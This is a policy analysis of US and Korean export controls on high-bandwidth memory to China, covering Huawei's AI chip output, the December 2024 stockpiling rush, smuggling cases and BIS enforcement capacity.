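American officials told CSIS that they hoped the equipment exemption would encourage Seoul to join the arrangement between the United States, Japan and the Netherlands. CSIS thought that the Korean government might prefer to stay outside and leave the controls to American law, because Beijing would then have less reason to retaliate against Korea. That reasoning is even stronger for HBM, because Seoul would not gain an exemption by joining.

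### Could Korea enforce a ban itself?

South Korea has its own export control law, the Foreign Trade Act, which requires exporters to get a government permit for "strategic items": weapons and civilian goods with military uses. The list of these items largely follows multilateral agreements such as the Wassenaar Arrangement, in which some forty governments coordinate controls on such goods. Wassenaar works by consensus and Russia is a member, so it is unlikely to adopt a control aimed at China's AI industry. The American control on HBM did not come from Wassenaar, so Korea would not gain an HBM control simply by updating its list to match Wassenaar's.

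The Act also has a catch-all provision that lets the government require permits for unlisted goods that might contribute to weapons programmes. After Russia invaded Ukraine in 2022, Seoul used it to restrict more than a thousand kinds of goods bound for Russia and Belarus. Korea can therefore restrict trade beyond the multilateral lists, and exporting without a required permit is a crime. A separate law on industrial technology restricts the transfer of important memory know-how, but it is of little use against ordinary sales of finished HBM stacks, because they are products.

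South Korea could probably enforce a ban on direct shipments better than the United States can. Only two companies make HBM in Korea. Korean customs officers can open their shipments before export, and investigators can search their offices and question their staff. These powers would not help much once the memory had reached a packaging plant in Taiwan or Malaysia, where Korean officials have no more right to search than American ones.

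### What changed in November 2026

BIS's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026) tightened the rules on AI chips but changed little for HBM. Its new control on data centres excludes HBM (3A090.c). It also introduced a licence requirement for chips going to Malaysia and four other countries. This extends an older requirement that exempted HBM sold by itself, so Korean HBM can probably still go to Malaysian packaging plants without a licence.

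BIS formally repealed most of the AI Diffusion Rule, but Morrison Foerster notes that it kept the worldwide scope of the foreign direct product rule for advanced computing goods. This matters more for Korea than the repeal does. A Korean memory stack that meets the tool test is under American jurisdiction wherever it is going, even when the sale needs no licence.

The November rule also did not give HBM the case-by-case review that BIS now applies to Nvidia's H200 and similar chips. The memory in those chips still faces a presumption of denial when sold on its own.

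In the November rule, BIS also warned that it would watch for countries that tolerate evasion of the rule and might respond with import restrictions or a lower status in the US export control system. Korea's present status allows Samsung and SK Hynix to use the exception for older HBM. However, the warning concerns evasion of the November controls, so it would not obviously apply if Korea failed to stop HBM smuggling.

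### Jurisdiction without inspectors

The American rules cover all three HBM producers and every generation now on sale, and they apply to Chinese buyers inside and outside China. A Korean company that moved production to another country would still be subject to them if it took its tools with it.

BIS needs Seoul's consent to search a factory in Icheon or open a crate at a Korean airport. It has only a few hundred employees to oversee trillions of dollars of exports, according to CSIS, and relies heavily on companies to police their own sales. Under the HBM rule, for example, sellers must write the code 3A090.c on their invoices when they ship controlled memory. Those who use the exception must keep the packaging firms' confirmations or their own counts of returned stacks, and produce them if BIS asks. The December rule also added eight "red flags", warning signs that exporters must resolve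 before a sale. One is an order from a new customer whose managers also work for a company on the Entity List.

Honest sellers can still miss such signs. Industry sources told CSIS that Huawei and other Chinese chip companies had obtained American equipment through shell companies that deceived the exporters. A similar shell company in Malaysia could order HBM from Korea, and the sale would look lawful to a manufacturer that had no reason to suspect who owned the buyer.

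BIS can punish a Korean company without entering Korea, by fining it or placing it on the Entity List. The 140 organisations it listed in December 2024 included some in South Korea. But BIS first has to learn of the violation. If the evidence is in Korean customs files or a Korean company's sales records, BIS may need help from the Korean government or the company to get it.

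## Has the memory restriction held down China's output of AI chips?

The memory restriction has probably reduced the number and quality of the AI chips China makes, but it has not stopped output from growing. Huawei, which makes most of China's AI accelerators, produced about 800,000 in 2025 and may produce 1.5 million in 2026. About half of the 2026 chips probably use a slower memory in place of HBM, and many of the others use Korean HBM that Chinese companies bought before the ban took full effect. The size of the restriction's effect is uncertain because nobody has a good estimate of how many chips Huawei would have made if it could buy HBM freely.

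### A forecast of collapse

In September 2025 analysts at the research firm SemiAnalysis predicted that Huawei would soon run out of memory. Patel, Kourabi and colleagues (2025), in *Huawei Ascend Production Ramp*, estimated that China had obtained 13 million foreign HBM stacks, most of them from Samsung in the months before the ban. Huawei's main accelerator at the time, the Ascend 910C, carries eight stacks. The number of accelerators that a given supply of memory allows is

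accelerators = stacks × packaging yield ÷ stacks per accelerator,

where packaging yield is the share of finished packages that work. If all of them work, 13 million stacks are enough for 13 / 8 = 1.6 million 910Cs, which is the figure Patel and colleagues give. A failed package usually wastes its memory as well as its logic dies, though. At a yield of 80%, the same stacks make only 1.3 million accelerators.

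They expected China's CXMT to produce about two million HBM stacks in 2026, enough for 250,000 910Cs at a perfect yield or 200,000 at 80%. They gave a range of 250,000 to 300,000, but 300,000 would take 2.4 million stacks even at a perfect yield. They expected the foreign stacks to run out by the end of 2025, so Huawei's production would fall from 805,000 accelerators in 2025 to about 300,000 in 2026, assuming no smuggling. They calculated that Huawei could make more than 5 million with unlimited memory.

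### Output in 2026

The research group Epoch AI estimates that Huawei will make 1.5 million accelerators in 2026, five times the forecast. It measures their combined computing capacity in H100-equivalents, each equal to the rated performance of one Nvidia H100. In the table, the unit counts are Epoch's, while the last two columns multiply them by approximate ratings for each chip:

| Source of memory | Accelerator | Units | H100-equivalents | Total bandwidth (million TB/s) |
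|---|---|---|---|---|
| Slower memory, not HBM | Ascend 950PR | 750,000 | 380,000 | 1.2 |
| Foreign HBM from before 2026 | Ascend 910C | 430,000 | 340,000 | 1.4 |
| Chinese HBM | Ascend 950DT | 240,000 | 120,000 | 1.0 |
| HBM smuggled in 2026 | Ascend 950DT | 80,000 | 40,000 | 0.3 |
| Total | | 1,500,000 | 880,000 | 3.9 |

By the same estimate, Nvidia will make 5.9 million chips, equivalent to 23 million H100s. Huawei's output of computing capacity is therefore just under 4% of Nvidia's, or 6% at the extremes of Epoch's confidence intervals. Other Chinese companies also design accelerators, but Epoch assumes that Huawei accounts for about 80% of China's production of AI computing capacity, which would put the national total at roughly 1.1 million H100-equivalents.

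Epoch estimated how much memory Huawei could get from each source and how many chips that memory would support. For the stockpile, it assumes Huawei received 80% of the 13 million foreign stacks, or 10.4 million. From late 2024 to the end of 2025, Huawei made about 300,000 of the older 910B, with four stacks each, and 610,000 of the 910C. At an 80% packaging yield, those chips used 7.6 million stacks, leaving 2.8 million, enough for 280,000 more 910Cs. HBM smuggled in 2025 saved enough of the stockpile for another 150,000.

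The result is very sensitive to the packaging yield, which affects both how much memory Huawei has already used and how many more chips it can make with the rest. The remaining stockpile is enough for about 150,000 910Cs at a yield of 70% and about 410,000 at 90%.

On these figures, Huawei started 2026 with more than four million foreign stacks, including those that smuggling had saved. The stockpile therefore lasted beyond 2025, longer than Patel and colleagues had predicted, and the restriction probably had little effect on output that year. Epoch expects Huawei to use up the rest in 2026.

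### How reliable the estimate is

The figure of 240,000 chips with Chinese HBM depends mostly on timing. CXMT was increasing its HBM production during 2026, and Epoch assumes that a wafer takes five months to become part of a finished accelerator. Without Epoch's two adjustments for timing, the figure would be four times as high.

Other evidence suggests that 240,000 is already too many. Downing (2026), in *China's memory giants have a record year as Huawei ships HBM*, reported in late November that no Chinese company was yet making HBM in volume. The Information reported that Huawei has told some customers its next flagship, the Ascend 960DT, will run largely on Samsung and SK Hynix memory (summarized in Stan 2026, *HBM smuggling*). Huawei would have little reason to rely on memory it can't legally buy if Chinese suppliers could meet its needs.

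The smuggling figure is weaker still, and Epoch calls it speculative. Epoch looked for unusual increases in the revenue of two electronics distributors and converted the excess into memory at $15 per gigabyte. That comes to $360 for a 24 GB stack, which is consistent with the "several hundred dollars" that a Shenzhen broker said an HBM3E unit had cost in late 2025. Stan reports that the broker's price had reached about $4,000 by November 2026. If the distributors' prices rose as much, the same revenue would represent only about a tenth as much memory. But the method misses anything smuggled by other companies, so the true figure could be higher or lower.

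Epoch's total matches a Wall Street Journal report that Huawei expected to ship 1.5 million units, but the match is limited evidence for the total because half of it also comes from Huawei's plans. Reuters (2026) reported in March, citing two people with knowledge of the matter, that Huawei planned to ship around 750,000 950PRs during the year. The Epoch and SemiAnalysis models are not independent either, since Epoch uses SemiAnalysis's figures for CXMT's capacity.

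### Substituting slower memory

Huawei's unit output could rise while HBM was scarce because the 950PR apparently doesn't use HBM. The 950PR and the 950DT contain the same logic dies, but different memory. The 950PR's memory delivers 1.6 terabytes per second (TB/s), half the bandwidth of the older 910C, while the 950DT's delivers 4 TB/s.

Epoch AI thinks the 950PR's memory is similar to LPDDR, the low-power DRAM that CXMT already makes in large quantities. It cites the memory's low bandwidth and a photograph, supposedly of the chip, in which the memory sits too far from the logic dies to be HBM. Huawei calls the memory its own HBM technology and has not revealed who makes it. Either way, it is much slower than the HBM in Huawei's other accelerators.

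Patel and colleagues considered this possibility in 2025 and rejected it because they thought slower memory was unsuitable for leading language models. Huawei addressed this problem by designing the 950PR for prefill, which is usually limited by calculating speed, and the 950DT for decode, which is usually limited by memory bandwidth. The 950DT can read 100 GB of weights 40 times a second, compared with 16 times for the 950PR.

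Counting accelerators therefore understates the restriction's effect on Huawei. The 950PR makes up half of the units in Epoch's estimate but provides less than a third of the memory bandwidth. If every 950PR had the 950DT's memory, Huawei's total bandwidth for the year would be almost 50% higher. The H100-equivalent figures don't reflect this loss because they measure only calculating speed, and the two chips count as equal on that measure.

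Chinese technology companies want the 950PR. They told Reuters that it responds faster than earlier Huawei chips and works better with software written for Nvidia chips. But an AI service needs chips for both prefill and decode, so without more 950DTs, each additional 950PR is less useful than the last.

### The price of HBM in China

Prices are better evidence that HBM is scarce in China, since they don't depend on guesses about yields or stockpiles. Reuters' *China's AI chipmakers raise prices as high-bandwidth memory shortage bites* (September 2026) reported that Huawei was quoting more than 250,000 yuan (about $37,000) for a 950DT card, 20% to 50% more than two months earlier. The 950PR had risen from about 60,000 yuan at the start of the year to more than 80,000, and the 910C from about 90,000 to more than 110,000. Cambricon, another Chinese chip designer, had also raised its prices.

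The 950DT costs about 170,000 yuan ($25,000) more than the 950PR. The two chips share their logic dies, so much of the difference is probably the price of better memory. At the Shenzhen broker's price, the 950DT's four memory stacks would cost $16,000, which is compatible with that explanation, though one unnamed broker is weak evidence.

Some of the price increase would have happened without export controls, since HBM is short everywhere. The difference between Chinese and foreign prices shows the effect of the restriction. People in the industry told Reuters that Chinese companies buying HBM on the grey market typically pay several times what buyers elsewhere pay. They would not pay that much if they could get enough from CXMT or lawful imports.

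Expensive memory also makes Huawei's chips less competitive. Epoch AI found that the 950DT, at an assumed price of $20,000, offered as much memory bandwidth per dollar as Nvidia's B300 at $40,000. At the price Huawei was quoting in September, the 950DT offers about half as much.

The sales forecast in Tom's Hardware's *Huawei expects 12 billion in AI chip revenue this year* also casts some doubt on how many 950DTs Huawei will sell this year. At early 2026 prices, Epoch's 750,000 950PRs and 430,000 910Cs alone would bring in about $12.5 billion, which is more than the forecast. The comparison is rough, because large customers may get discounts and Huawei may book some sales in 2027, but it is consistent with Downing's account of Chinese HBM production.

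### Could logic dies be the real limit?

SMIC, China's leading foundry, makes the 950's logic dies without extreme ultraviolet lithography machines, which export controls keep out of China. Its yields on large dies are poor. So Huawei's output might be low because of the controls on chipmaking equipment rather than those on memory.

Something besides HBM is quite likely limiting production of Huawei's 950PR. Tom's Hardware reports that Huawei's ability to fill orders depends on SMIC and that 750,000 units will probably not meet demand. If HBM were Huawei's only constraint, it could meet that demand by making more 950PRs. It isn't doing so, which means something else is also short, whether logic dies, packaging capacity or the slower memory the chip uses.

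The claim that Huawei could make more than 5 million 910Cs with enough memory also depends on SMIC's yield. Each 910C needs two dies of about 665 mm², and about 80 such dies fit on a 300 mm wafer. If half of the dies work, making 5 million accelerators a year takes about 21,000 wafers a month, roughly a third of the advanced capacity that Patel and colleagues expected SMIC to have in 2026. If only a fifth work, it takes about 52,000 wafers a month, nearly all of that capacity, leaving almost none for phone processors and other companies' AI chips.

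Huawei had also relied on dies from abroad. It got more than 2.9 million Ascend dies from TSMC, in breach of US export controls, and used them for much of its production through 2024 and 2025. Patel and colleagues expected these dies to run out by mid-2026, but thought SMIC had expanded enough by then to replace them.

Huawei's own plans were far below 5 million. Bloomberg's *Huawei to double output of AI chip as Nvidia wavers in China* (2025) reported that the company meant to make about 600,000 910Cs in 2026 and up to 1.6 million Ascend dies in all, enough for 800,000 accelerators at two dies each. Huawei presumably knew how much memory it could get when it made this plan, so the plan doesn't show how many it would have made with more. Epoch's estimate of 1.5 million accelerators implies 3 million dies, so either Huawei raised its target substantially or the estimate is too high.

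### What Huawei could have bought without the ban

Without the restriction, Huawei would still have had to compete with Nvidia and other buyers for a limited supply of HBM. At eight stacks per chip, five million 910Cs need 40 million stacks, before packaging losses, and Nvidia's 5.9 million chips for 2026 need about 47 million. The 910C uses older and smaller stacks, but Huawei would still have needed almost as many as Nvidia, the world's largest HBM buyer, in a year when memory makers could not meet demand.

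"Over 5 million" is therefore an upper limit set by the supply of logic dies, not an estimate of how many accelerators the restriction prevented. Without the restriction, Huawei would surely have obtained some of the HBM it needed. It got large quantities of Samsung's HBM through other Chinese companies until the ban, and Chinese buyers now pay far more than the normal price. But the restriction could have prevented anywhere from a few hundred thousand to a few million accelerators.

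Even 5 million 910Cs would equal only about 4 million H100-equivalents, or 17% of Nvidia's output in 2026. Memory can explain a large part of Huawei's disadvantage, but most of the gap with Nvidia would remain without the ban.

Competition from Nvidia inside China is a less convincing explanation for Huawei's low output. Tom's Hardware puts Nvidia's share of the Chinese market at zero. Huawei would also have trouble selling its chips if it were losing customers to Nvidia, but buyers are short of Chinese chips too. Reuters reports that Iluvatar CoreX, a smaller Chinese designer, has even given ByteDance, the owner of TikTok, chips it had set aside for its own use.

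That could change if Nvidia resumes large sales in China. The Next Web's *Chip export controls were not a major topic in Beijing* reports that clearances for Nvidia's H200 came within days of President Trump's visit to Beijing in May 2026. Each H200 sold there would legally bring in the HBM built into it, so China would gain computing capacity even if Huawei made no more chips.

### Beijing's request for relief

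The Chinese government apparently also saw memory as a serious constraint. In August 2025, Chinese officials told experts in Washington that they wanted the Trump administration to relax the HBM controls as part of a trade deal, according to a Financial Times report summarised in Reuters' *China wants US to ease AI chip restrictions before possible Trump-Xi summit* (2025). Beijing was concerned that the controls made it harder for Huawei and others to develop AI chips.

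Patel and colleagues point out that the officials did not ask for access to TSMC or for lithography tools. If logic dies had been the more urgent problem, they would probably have asked for help with those first. Semafor's *China pushes for looser chip controls in US trade talks* (2025) quotes an insider who told the Financial Times that relaxing the controls "would be a gift to Huawei and SMIC". SMIC makes no HBM, so it would benefit mainly because Huawei could use more of SMIC's logic dies.

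Beijing may also have made the request because it thought Washington was more likely to give way on memory than on lithography, which Washington had restricted for longer. Huawei still had millions of foreign memory stacks in August 2025, so the request probably reflected worry about 2026 more than a shortage at the time.

Washington has not granted the request. US Trade Representative Jamieson Greer said chip controls were not a major topic at the Beijing summit in May 2026. When Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen in November, their disputes over AI chips and export controls remained unresolved (Ng, 2026, *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger*).

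### More memory in 2028

Once the stockpile is gone, Huawei's output of chips with HBM will depend on Chinese HBM production and smuggling. Epoch AI estimates that with Chinese HBM alone, Huawei could make just under 1 million H100-equivalents in 2028, about 1% of Nvidia's output.

Epoch also considers what would happen if Huawei smuggled in ten times as much HBM as Chinese suppliers could provide that year. Its output would rise to about 11 million H100-equivalents, still only 11% of Nvidia's. Epoch calls smuggling on this scale implausible. Even at $15 per gigabyte, the memory would cost more than $40 billion, over 60% of what SK Hynix and Samsung together earn from HBM in a year at their recent rate.

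The benefit of extra memory is limited because Nvidia's chips are improving faster than Huawei's. Epoch splits the gap between the two companies into the amount of usable HBM each has and the computing capacity each gets from a gigabyte of it. Counting only Chinese HBM on Huawei's side, the gap is

2026: 73 (memory) × 2.7 (computing per gigabyte) ≈ 200,

2028: 11 (memory) × 9 (computing per gigabyte) ≈ 100.

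On a logarithmic scale, memory accounts for about four-fifths of the gap in 2026 and about half in 2028. These figures depend on Huawei getting enough logic dies and packaging to use all its memory. If either runs short before memory does, Epoch treats its estimates of output from Chinese HBM as upper limits.

In the smuggling scenario, logic dies would probably run short. Huawei's main accelerator in 2028 should be the Ascend 960, with about the calculating speed of one H100. Huawei plans for the 960 to double the 950's performance on the same manufacturing process, which probably means using twice as much silicon. If each 960 has four dies of the 950's size and half of all dies work, 11 million 960s would take about 50,000 wafers a month. SemiAnalysis expected SMIC to have capacity for 80,000 advanced wafers a month by 2027, shared among AI chips, phone chips and all other products.

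## Are three producers easier to police than many resellers?

Three producers are easier to police than many resellers, but only until the first buyer takes delivery, and only if the rules forbid the sale. By the most detailed count, Samsung shipped more than half of China's stockpile of foreign HBM in December 2024, in the four weeks between BIS's announcement of its ban and the date sellers had to comply. The new rule still allowed those sales, so better inspection would not have stopped them.

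### Why few sellers should help

Officials can start tracing the world's HBM with the sales records of three companies, whose factories are too large to hide or move. A smuggler can't set up a fourth producer, but almost anyone can register a company that resells computers.

HBM also has few lawful buyers, which may matter just as much. The companies with a good reason to order thousands of stacks are mostly chip designers and their packaging firms, so a seller should question a large order from an unknown trading company. A large order for AI servers gives less reason for suspicion, because many kinds of business buy them.

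Advance orders also make policing easier. IEEE ComSoc's *Huawei to Double Output of Ascend AI chips in 2026* (2025) reports that OpenAI ordered HBM from both Korean companies for a project in the United Arab Emirates, and much other memory is under long-term contract. A producer that has promised most of its stacks to such customers has few left to sell elsewhere, and a customer that receives fewer than it ordered will complain. But this protection comes from the shortage of memory, not from the number of producers. In 2024, when Samsung was struggling to sell HBM to Western chip companies, it had plenty to spare.

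BIS can tell a company by letter that it needs a licence for a particular product, without first publishing a rule, as it did with Nvidia in August 2022. Letters to the three producers would cover nearly all the world's HBM. BIS could not write to every server reseller because it doesn't know who they all are.

The producers also have a lot to lose. Kessler (2026), the head of BIS, told Congress in *FY27 BIS Budget* that the agency's penalties rose from $16 million in 2024 to $324 million in 2025. Recent penalties include $252 million for the toolmaker Applied Materials and $95 million for Cadence. CSIS's *Trump Administration Ratchets Up Export Control Penalties* (2026) reports that the government has been training exporters less while fining them more. Exporters therefore have to rely more on their own compliance staff, which Samsung can easily afford but a small dealer often cannot.

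But the same penalties are also evidence against the argument. Applied Materials and Cadence are large, well-known companies with plenty of lawyers, and BIS still had to penalise them. TSMC, whose dies ended up with Huawei, is even closer to the memory makers' situation. SemiAnalysis' *Huawei AI CloudMatrix 384* put the fine TSMC was facing at $1 billion, about twice its profit on those dies. By the test *p* × *F* > *G*, a fine of twice the profit deters only a company that thinks its chance of punishment is above 50%. SK Hynix and Samsung have more to fear from losing American tools than from a fine, but the same was true of TSMC.

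### Servers and their middlemen

Whether controlled goods leak depends more on what happens after the first sale than on how many companies make them. Nvidia is a single company and HBM has three producers, yet prosecutors keep finding Nvidia's chips on their way to China. Server makers build the chips into servers and sell them to cloud companies and distributors, some of which resell or rent them out.

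Megaspeed, a Singapore company with data centres in the region, is the best-known case. Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia's biggest SEA customer exposes the limits of US AI export controls* traces it to a Chinese gaming business and reports that it committed to buying billions of dollars' worth of Nvidia hardware in a short time. American officials noticed that the volume of chips it imported did not match the data centres it had disclosed.

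Commerce opened an investigation in 2024, according to its joint statement with the Department of Justice (2026), and asked Nvidia for sales records in May 2025. In June Nvidia put Megaspeed on its "no sell" list. The same month, BIS agents and Singaporean police inspected Megaspeed on site and interviewed its chief executive.

Nvidia, as the original seller, could cut off a suspect customer within about a month of the request for records. Finding out what happened to the chips already sold took much longer. In November 2026, about two years after the investigation began, the two departments were still referring to "any criminal conduct that may have occurred".

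Middlemen may not be the only reason for the delay. Stanciuc (2026), in *Commerce halted its Megaspeed probe after Nvidia’s lawyer stepped in*, relayed a New York Times report that Commerce had stopped its inquiry after Nvidia's lawyer intervened. The joint statement, issued eight days later, disputed "inaccurate information" in the press and said that the Justice Department had taken the lead in the criminal case after the June inspection.

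In December, CBS News' *Lutnick, deputies impeded probes into Nvidia chip smuggling, insiders say* (2026) reported that Commerce investigators had turned to the FBI because of interference from Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick and others. Political Wire's *Lutnick and Aides Impeded Probes Into Chip Smuggling* (2026) quotes a passage saying that dozens of inquiries into Nvidia chips "ground virtually to a halt" in 2025. The departments point to seventeen people charged in six chip-smuggling investigations, but other cases could still have stalled.

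If the press reports are right, a seller's size both helps and hinders enforcement, because a large company has reason to fear a fine but can also get its lawyer a hearing at the Commerce Department. Samsung and SK Hynix could expect a hearing too, and the South Korean government could speak for them.

In another case, prosecutors accuse a co-founder of the American server maker Supermicro of sending $2.5 billion worth of its servers to China through a sham company in Southeast Asia. The co-founder has pleaded not guilty, according to Fortune (2026). Bloomberg's *US Said to Suspect Nvidia Chips Smuggled to Alibaba Via Thailand* (2026) reports that the alleged scheme used a "rotating cast" of outside brokers. Blacklisting one broker achieves little if another can take over the next deal, but nobody can replace an HBM producer that way.

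### Where to spend twenty inspections

An example shows how much it matters where officials inspect. Suppose producers ship 100 consignments in a month, and buyers resell each in twenty smaller lots, making 2,000 resales. (Resale on this scale is more typical of servers than of HBM.) One consignment goes to a front company that will send all of it to China. Officials have time for twenty checks.

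Assume first that officials always recognise an illegal sale when they check one. If they check twenty first sales at random, they have a 20% chance of finding the bad consignment, and finding it stops all twenty lots. If they check twenty resales instead, they see 1% of the lots and can expect to stop 1% of the diverted goods. They would have to check 400 resales to expect the same result as from twenty checks on first sales.

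However, the chance of finding anything illegal is nearly the same in both cases. Twenty of the 2,000 resales are illegal, so the chance of finding at least one is about 1 − 0.99²⁰, or 18%. If officials could trace that lot back to its consignment, they might recover much of the rest. Tom's Hardware notes that tracing gets considerably harder once chips are inside complete servers.

The assumption that officials always recognise an illegal sale is too kind to first-sale checks. A front company's order can look respectable on paper, while a delivery to a dealer in Shenzhen looks like what it is. Suppose that officials recognise only one in ten bad first sales but eight in ten bad resales:

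| Twenty checks on | Chance of recognising a bad sale | Chance of finding any diversion | Expected share of diverted goods stopped |
|---|---|---|---|
| First sales | 100% | 20% | 20% |
| Resales | 100% | 18% | 1% |
| First sales | 10% | 2% | 2% |
| Resales | 80% | 15% | 0.8% |

Checking first sales still stops more goods, but checking resales is now much more likely to reveal that diversion is happening. Because each consignment is split into twenty lots, checking first sales stops more goods whenever the chance of recognising a bad first sale is more than a twentieth of the chance of recognising a bad resale.

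The advantage disappears if the first buyer is honest and a later one is not. The first sale is then legitimate, and officials could check all 100 without finding anything wrong. The exception for older HBM addresses this by making packaging firms account for the stacks they receive. A producer selling newer memory to a packaging plant outside China has no such count to rely on, and restricted memory has reached China through intermediaries since the ban.

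### The rush of December 2024

The events of late 2024 are a hard test for the argument that a few sellers are easier to police, because one of the three producers supplied most of China's stockpile. Patel and colleagues count 13 million stacks in total. Samsung shipped 11.4 million of them directly to China, including 7 million in the four weeks before the compliance date, and the rest came from other suppliers or by other routes.

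AI Frontiers reaches 13 million by a different sum. It adds the 7 million from December to 6 million that Huawei and the Chinese internet company Baidu had already stockpiled, and attributes all of them to Samsung. The two accounts fit together if we split up the larger one:

4.4 million (Samsung, outside the December rush) + 1.6 million (others) = 6 million.

The 6 million in AI Frontiers' sum therefore seems to include every stack outside the December rush, even those that Samsung did not ship directly. SemiAnalysis's earlier article may have caused the confusion by giving the 13 million total in the same sentence that named Samsung as China's leading supplier. AI Frontiers mentions that a smaller part of Huawei's stock came from SK Hynix, which fits better with SemiAnalysis's later count, where Samsung directly supplied 88% of the total.

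The accounts agree on the size of the stockpile and on December, but disagree about who supplied 1.6 million stacks. Their agreement is not strong confirmation, because the figures probably all come from SemiAnalysis.

The December shipments totaled seven million stacks, almost as many as Epoch AI estimates Huawei used from late 2024 to the end of 2025. Seven million is also more than fifteen times the number that Epoch's admittedly speculative smuggling estimate implies for 2026.

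### A failure of design

Samsung's December sales fell within the grace period, so they did not break the new rule. When asked about its parts in Huawei's AI systems, Samsung told Wccftech that it "strictly complies" with American export regulations.

Older restrictions on Huawei still applied during the grace period. Since 2020, companies have needed a licence to supply Huawei with chips made using American tools, including through a middleman if the seller knows where the chips are going. Patel and colleagues write that Samsung sold memory to Chinese customers who funnelled it to Huawei, though they do not allege that Samsung knew. The customers presumably did know, so this may also have been an enforcement failure, but it happened after the first sale, inside China, where BIS has least power to investigate.

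For the producers themselves, the problem was the coverage of the rules, not detection or deterrence. BIS knew who made HBM and could have learned from Samsung's invoices how much was going to China, but it had not yet made those sales illegal, so doubling its staff would not have stopped them.

Grace periods give companies time to find out which products a new rule covers and to deal with goods already on their way. That is a good reason for delay when a rule affects thousands of exporters, but a weak one when it affects only three producers, all of which know the bandwidth and dimensions of their own stacks.

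Having few sellers also made the mistake more damaging. One manufacturer with a large inventory could deliver millions of stacks in a month, which a network of small brokers would have struggled to do. A producer whose compliance would cut off much of the supply can also fill a large stockpile before the rule takes effect.

### BIS's staff and budget

BIS is still small for the work it has to do. GAO, the audit office of the US Congress, found that BIS's funded positions rose from 403 to 585 between 2013 and 2024. More than half of its added funding came in 2022 and 2023, and BIS spent that money mainly on enforcing controls against Russia and on a new office for the security of communications technology. GAO also found that BIS had no long-term plan for its workforce.

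Its funding has been unsteady since then. In March 2025 the White House budget office withheld $20 million, which senators quoted in Washington Trade & Tariff Letter's *BIS Budget Cuts Draw Further Fire* put at 10.5% of the agency's budget. Congress then raised BIS's funding by $44 million for the 2026 fiscal year, to $235 million, according to the Senate Appropriations Committee's *FY26 CJS Conference Bill Summary*. AI Frontiers had wanted $303 million. The administration has since asked for much more:

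| | Fiscal year 2026 | Request for 2027 |
|---|---|---|
| BIS as a whole | $235 million | $450 million |
| Enforcement unit | $122 million | $301 million |
| Enforcement positions | 299 | 669 |
| Enforcement officials stationed abroad | 25 | 65 |

The House Appropriations Committee's *Fiscal Year 2027 Commerce, Justice, Science, and Related Agencies Appropriations Bill* would grant the full $450 million, though a committee's bill does not settle the budget. *BIS Looks to Significantly Expand Enforcement in FY 2027*, by the trade law firm Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg, says the request includes 290 more enforcement agents. Kessler told Congress that present resources were "spread too thin" and that the unit should be "orders of magnitude larger". As an agency head asking for money, he had an incentive to say this, but 25 officials abroad is very few for a worldwide system of controls.

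A shortage of staff matters much more for policing servers than for policing first sales of HBM. Assigning ten people to each of the three memory producers would take only a tenth of BIS's present enforcement positions, but even 669 positions would not be enough to follow every server through every resale. For HBM, extra staff would be most useful beyond the first buyer, in places such as Malaysia and Taiwan, where they need the local government's help. The Megaspeed inspection took place with Singaporean police for the same reason.

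AI Frontiers also recommends paying whistleblowers out of the penalties their information leads to, as the proposed Stop Stealing Our Chips Act would. That would probably work better against producers than against small resellers, because a large memory maker has many employees who might notice a suspicious customer, while a shell company may consist of two people who are both complicit.

### Less warning, and what it costs

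After the December rush, AI Frontiers proposed that BIS issue future controls with as little notice as possible. BIS wrote four weeks of notice into the rule, but by AI Frontiers' account, Washington had already been signalling for about nine months before that that HBM controls were coming. Patel and colleagues likewise blame the government and the press for advertising the restrictions long in advance.

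Removing the four-week grace period would have been simple and might have kept up to 7 million HBM stacks out of China, enough for 875,000 of Huawei's 910C accelerators, or 700,000 at a packaging yield of 80%. The actual reduction would have been smaller. HBM takes months to make, so Samsung must have shipped mostly from stock or from production already under way, and buyers who expected no grace period would have tried to take delivery sooner.

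BIS could also have kept the four weeks but limited each producer to its usual monthly sales. If Samsung's other 4.4 million stacks went to China evenly over the nine months of signalling, it usually sold about 490,000 a month, and a limit at that level would have stopped more than 90% of the December shipments. Enforcing such a limit on hundreds of dealers would be practically impossible, but for HBM, BIS could check it using the invoices of just three producers.

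BIS has moved faster more recently. It issued its rule on data centres on 16 November 2026, according to the law firm Wiley's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities* (2026), and it took effect three days later. EconoTimes' *U.S. Tightens AI Chip Access Rules as Lawmakers Probe Megaspeed Case* (2026) reports that facilities already serving the restricted companies got 90 days to obtain licences. This gave existing operations time to adjust without giving every new shipment the same delay. But Wiley calls the rule "long-awaited", so companies had plenty of informal warning.

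The informal warning is harder to eliminate, because much of it comes from consulting allies. AI Frontiers accepts that less notice would mean less support from them, but considers speed more important. That is doubtful for chipmaking equipment. Patel and colleagues note that Japan and the Netherlands often match American controls six months late or not at all, and that Chinese companies use the gap to order years' worth of tools. An unannounced American rule would immediately stop American toolmakers from filling those orders, while leaving their foreign competitors free to take them.

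The American rules bind all three HBM producers, so BIS could ban exports of a new kind of memory overnight without waiting for Seoul to pass a matching rule. It would still need Korean officials' help to investigate a suspected breach, and they might be slower to give it if they had learned of the ban from the news.

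## How does restricted memory still reach China?

Restricted memory still reaches China inside finished chips, according to the two most detailed accounts published since the ban. BIS requires a licence to send China high-bandwidth memory (HBM) as a separate product, but it judges a finished chip by how fast its processor calculates. A chip that combines HBM with a weak processor can therefore pass as unrestricted. The quantities are probably small compared with what Samsung shipped in December 2024, though some of the memory is newer and faster.

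### What the rule leaves out

BIS rates a processor by its total processing performance (TPP):

TPP = 2 × trillions of multiply-and-add operations per second × bit length of the operation.

An Nvidia H100 has a total processing performance (TPP) of about 15,800. According to the Compute Law Blog, BIS controls any chip with a TPP of 4,800 or more, and some chips with lower scores if their performance per square millimetre of die is high enough. A chip with a TPP below 1,600 meets none of the tests. The formula does not include memory, so adding HBM to a slow processor does not change its classification.

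BIS chose this approach deliberately, explaining in the Federal Register (2024) that the controls on a finished product were enough to deal with the memory inside it, and that some harmless consumer electronics contain HBM. It barred loose HBM from two licence exceptions because it worried that someone would divert the stacks into AI accelerators. It did not apply the same reasoning to stacks that a buyer might remove from a finished chip.

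But the exclusion for finished chips applies only "where the dominant function of the co-packaged integrated circuit is processing". TechRadar's *Smugglers are reportedly soldering top-tier HBM onto deliberately useless processors* argues that processing is hardly the dominant function of a package whose value is almost all in its memory. If that is right, these shipments already need a licence, and the problem is enforcement as well as coverage. SemiAnalysis, which exposed the trade in 2025, however, thought the shipments were technically allowed.

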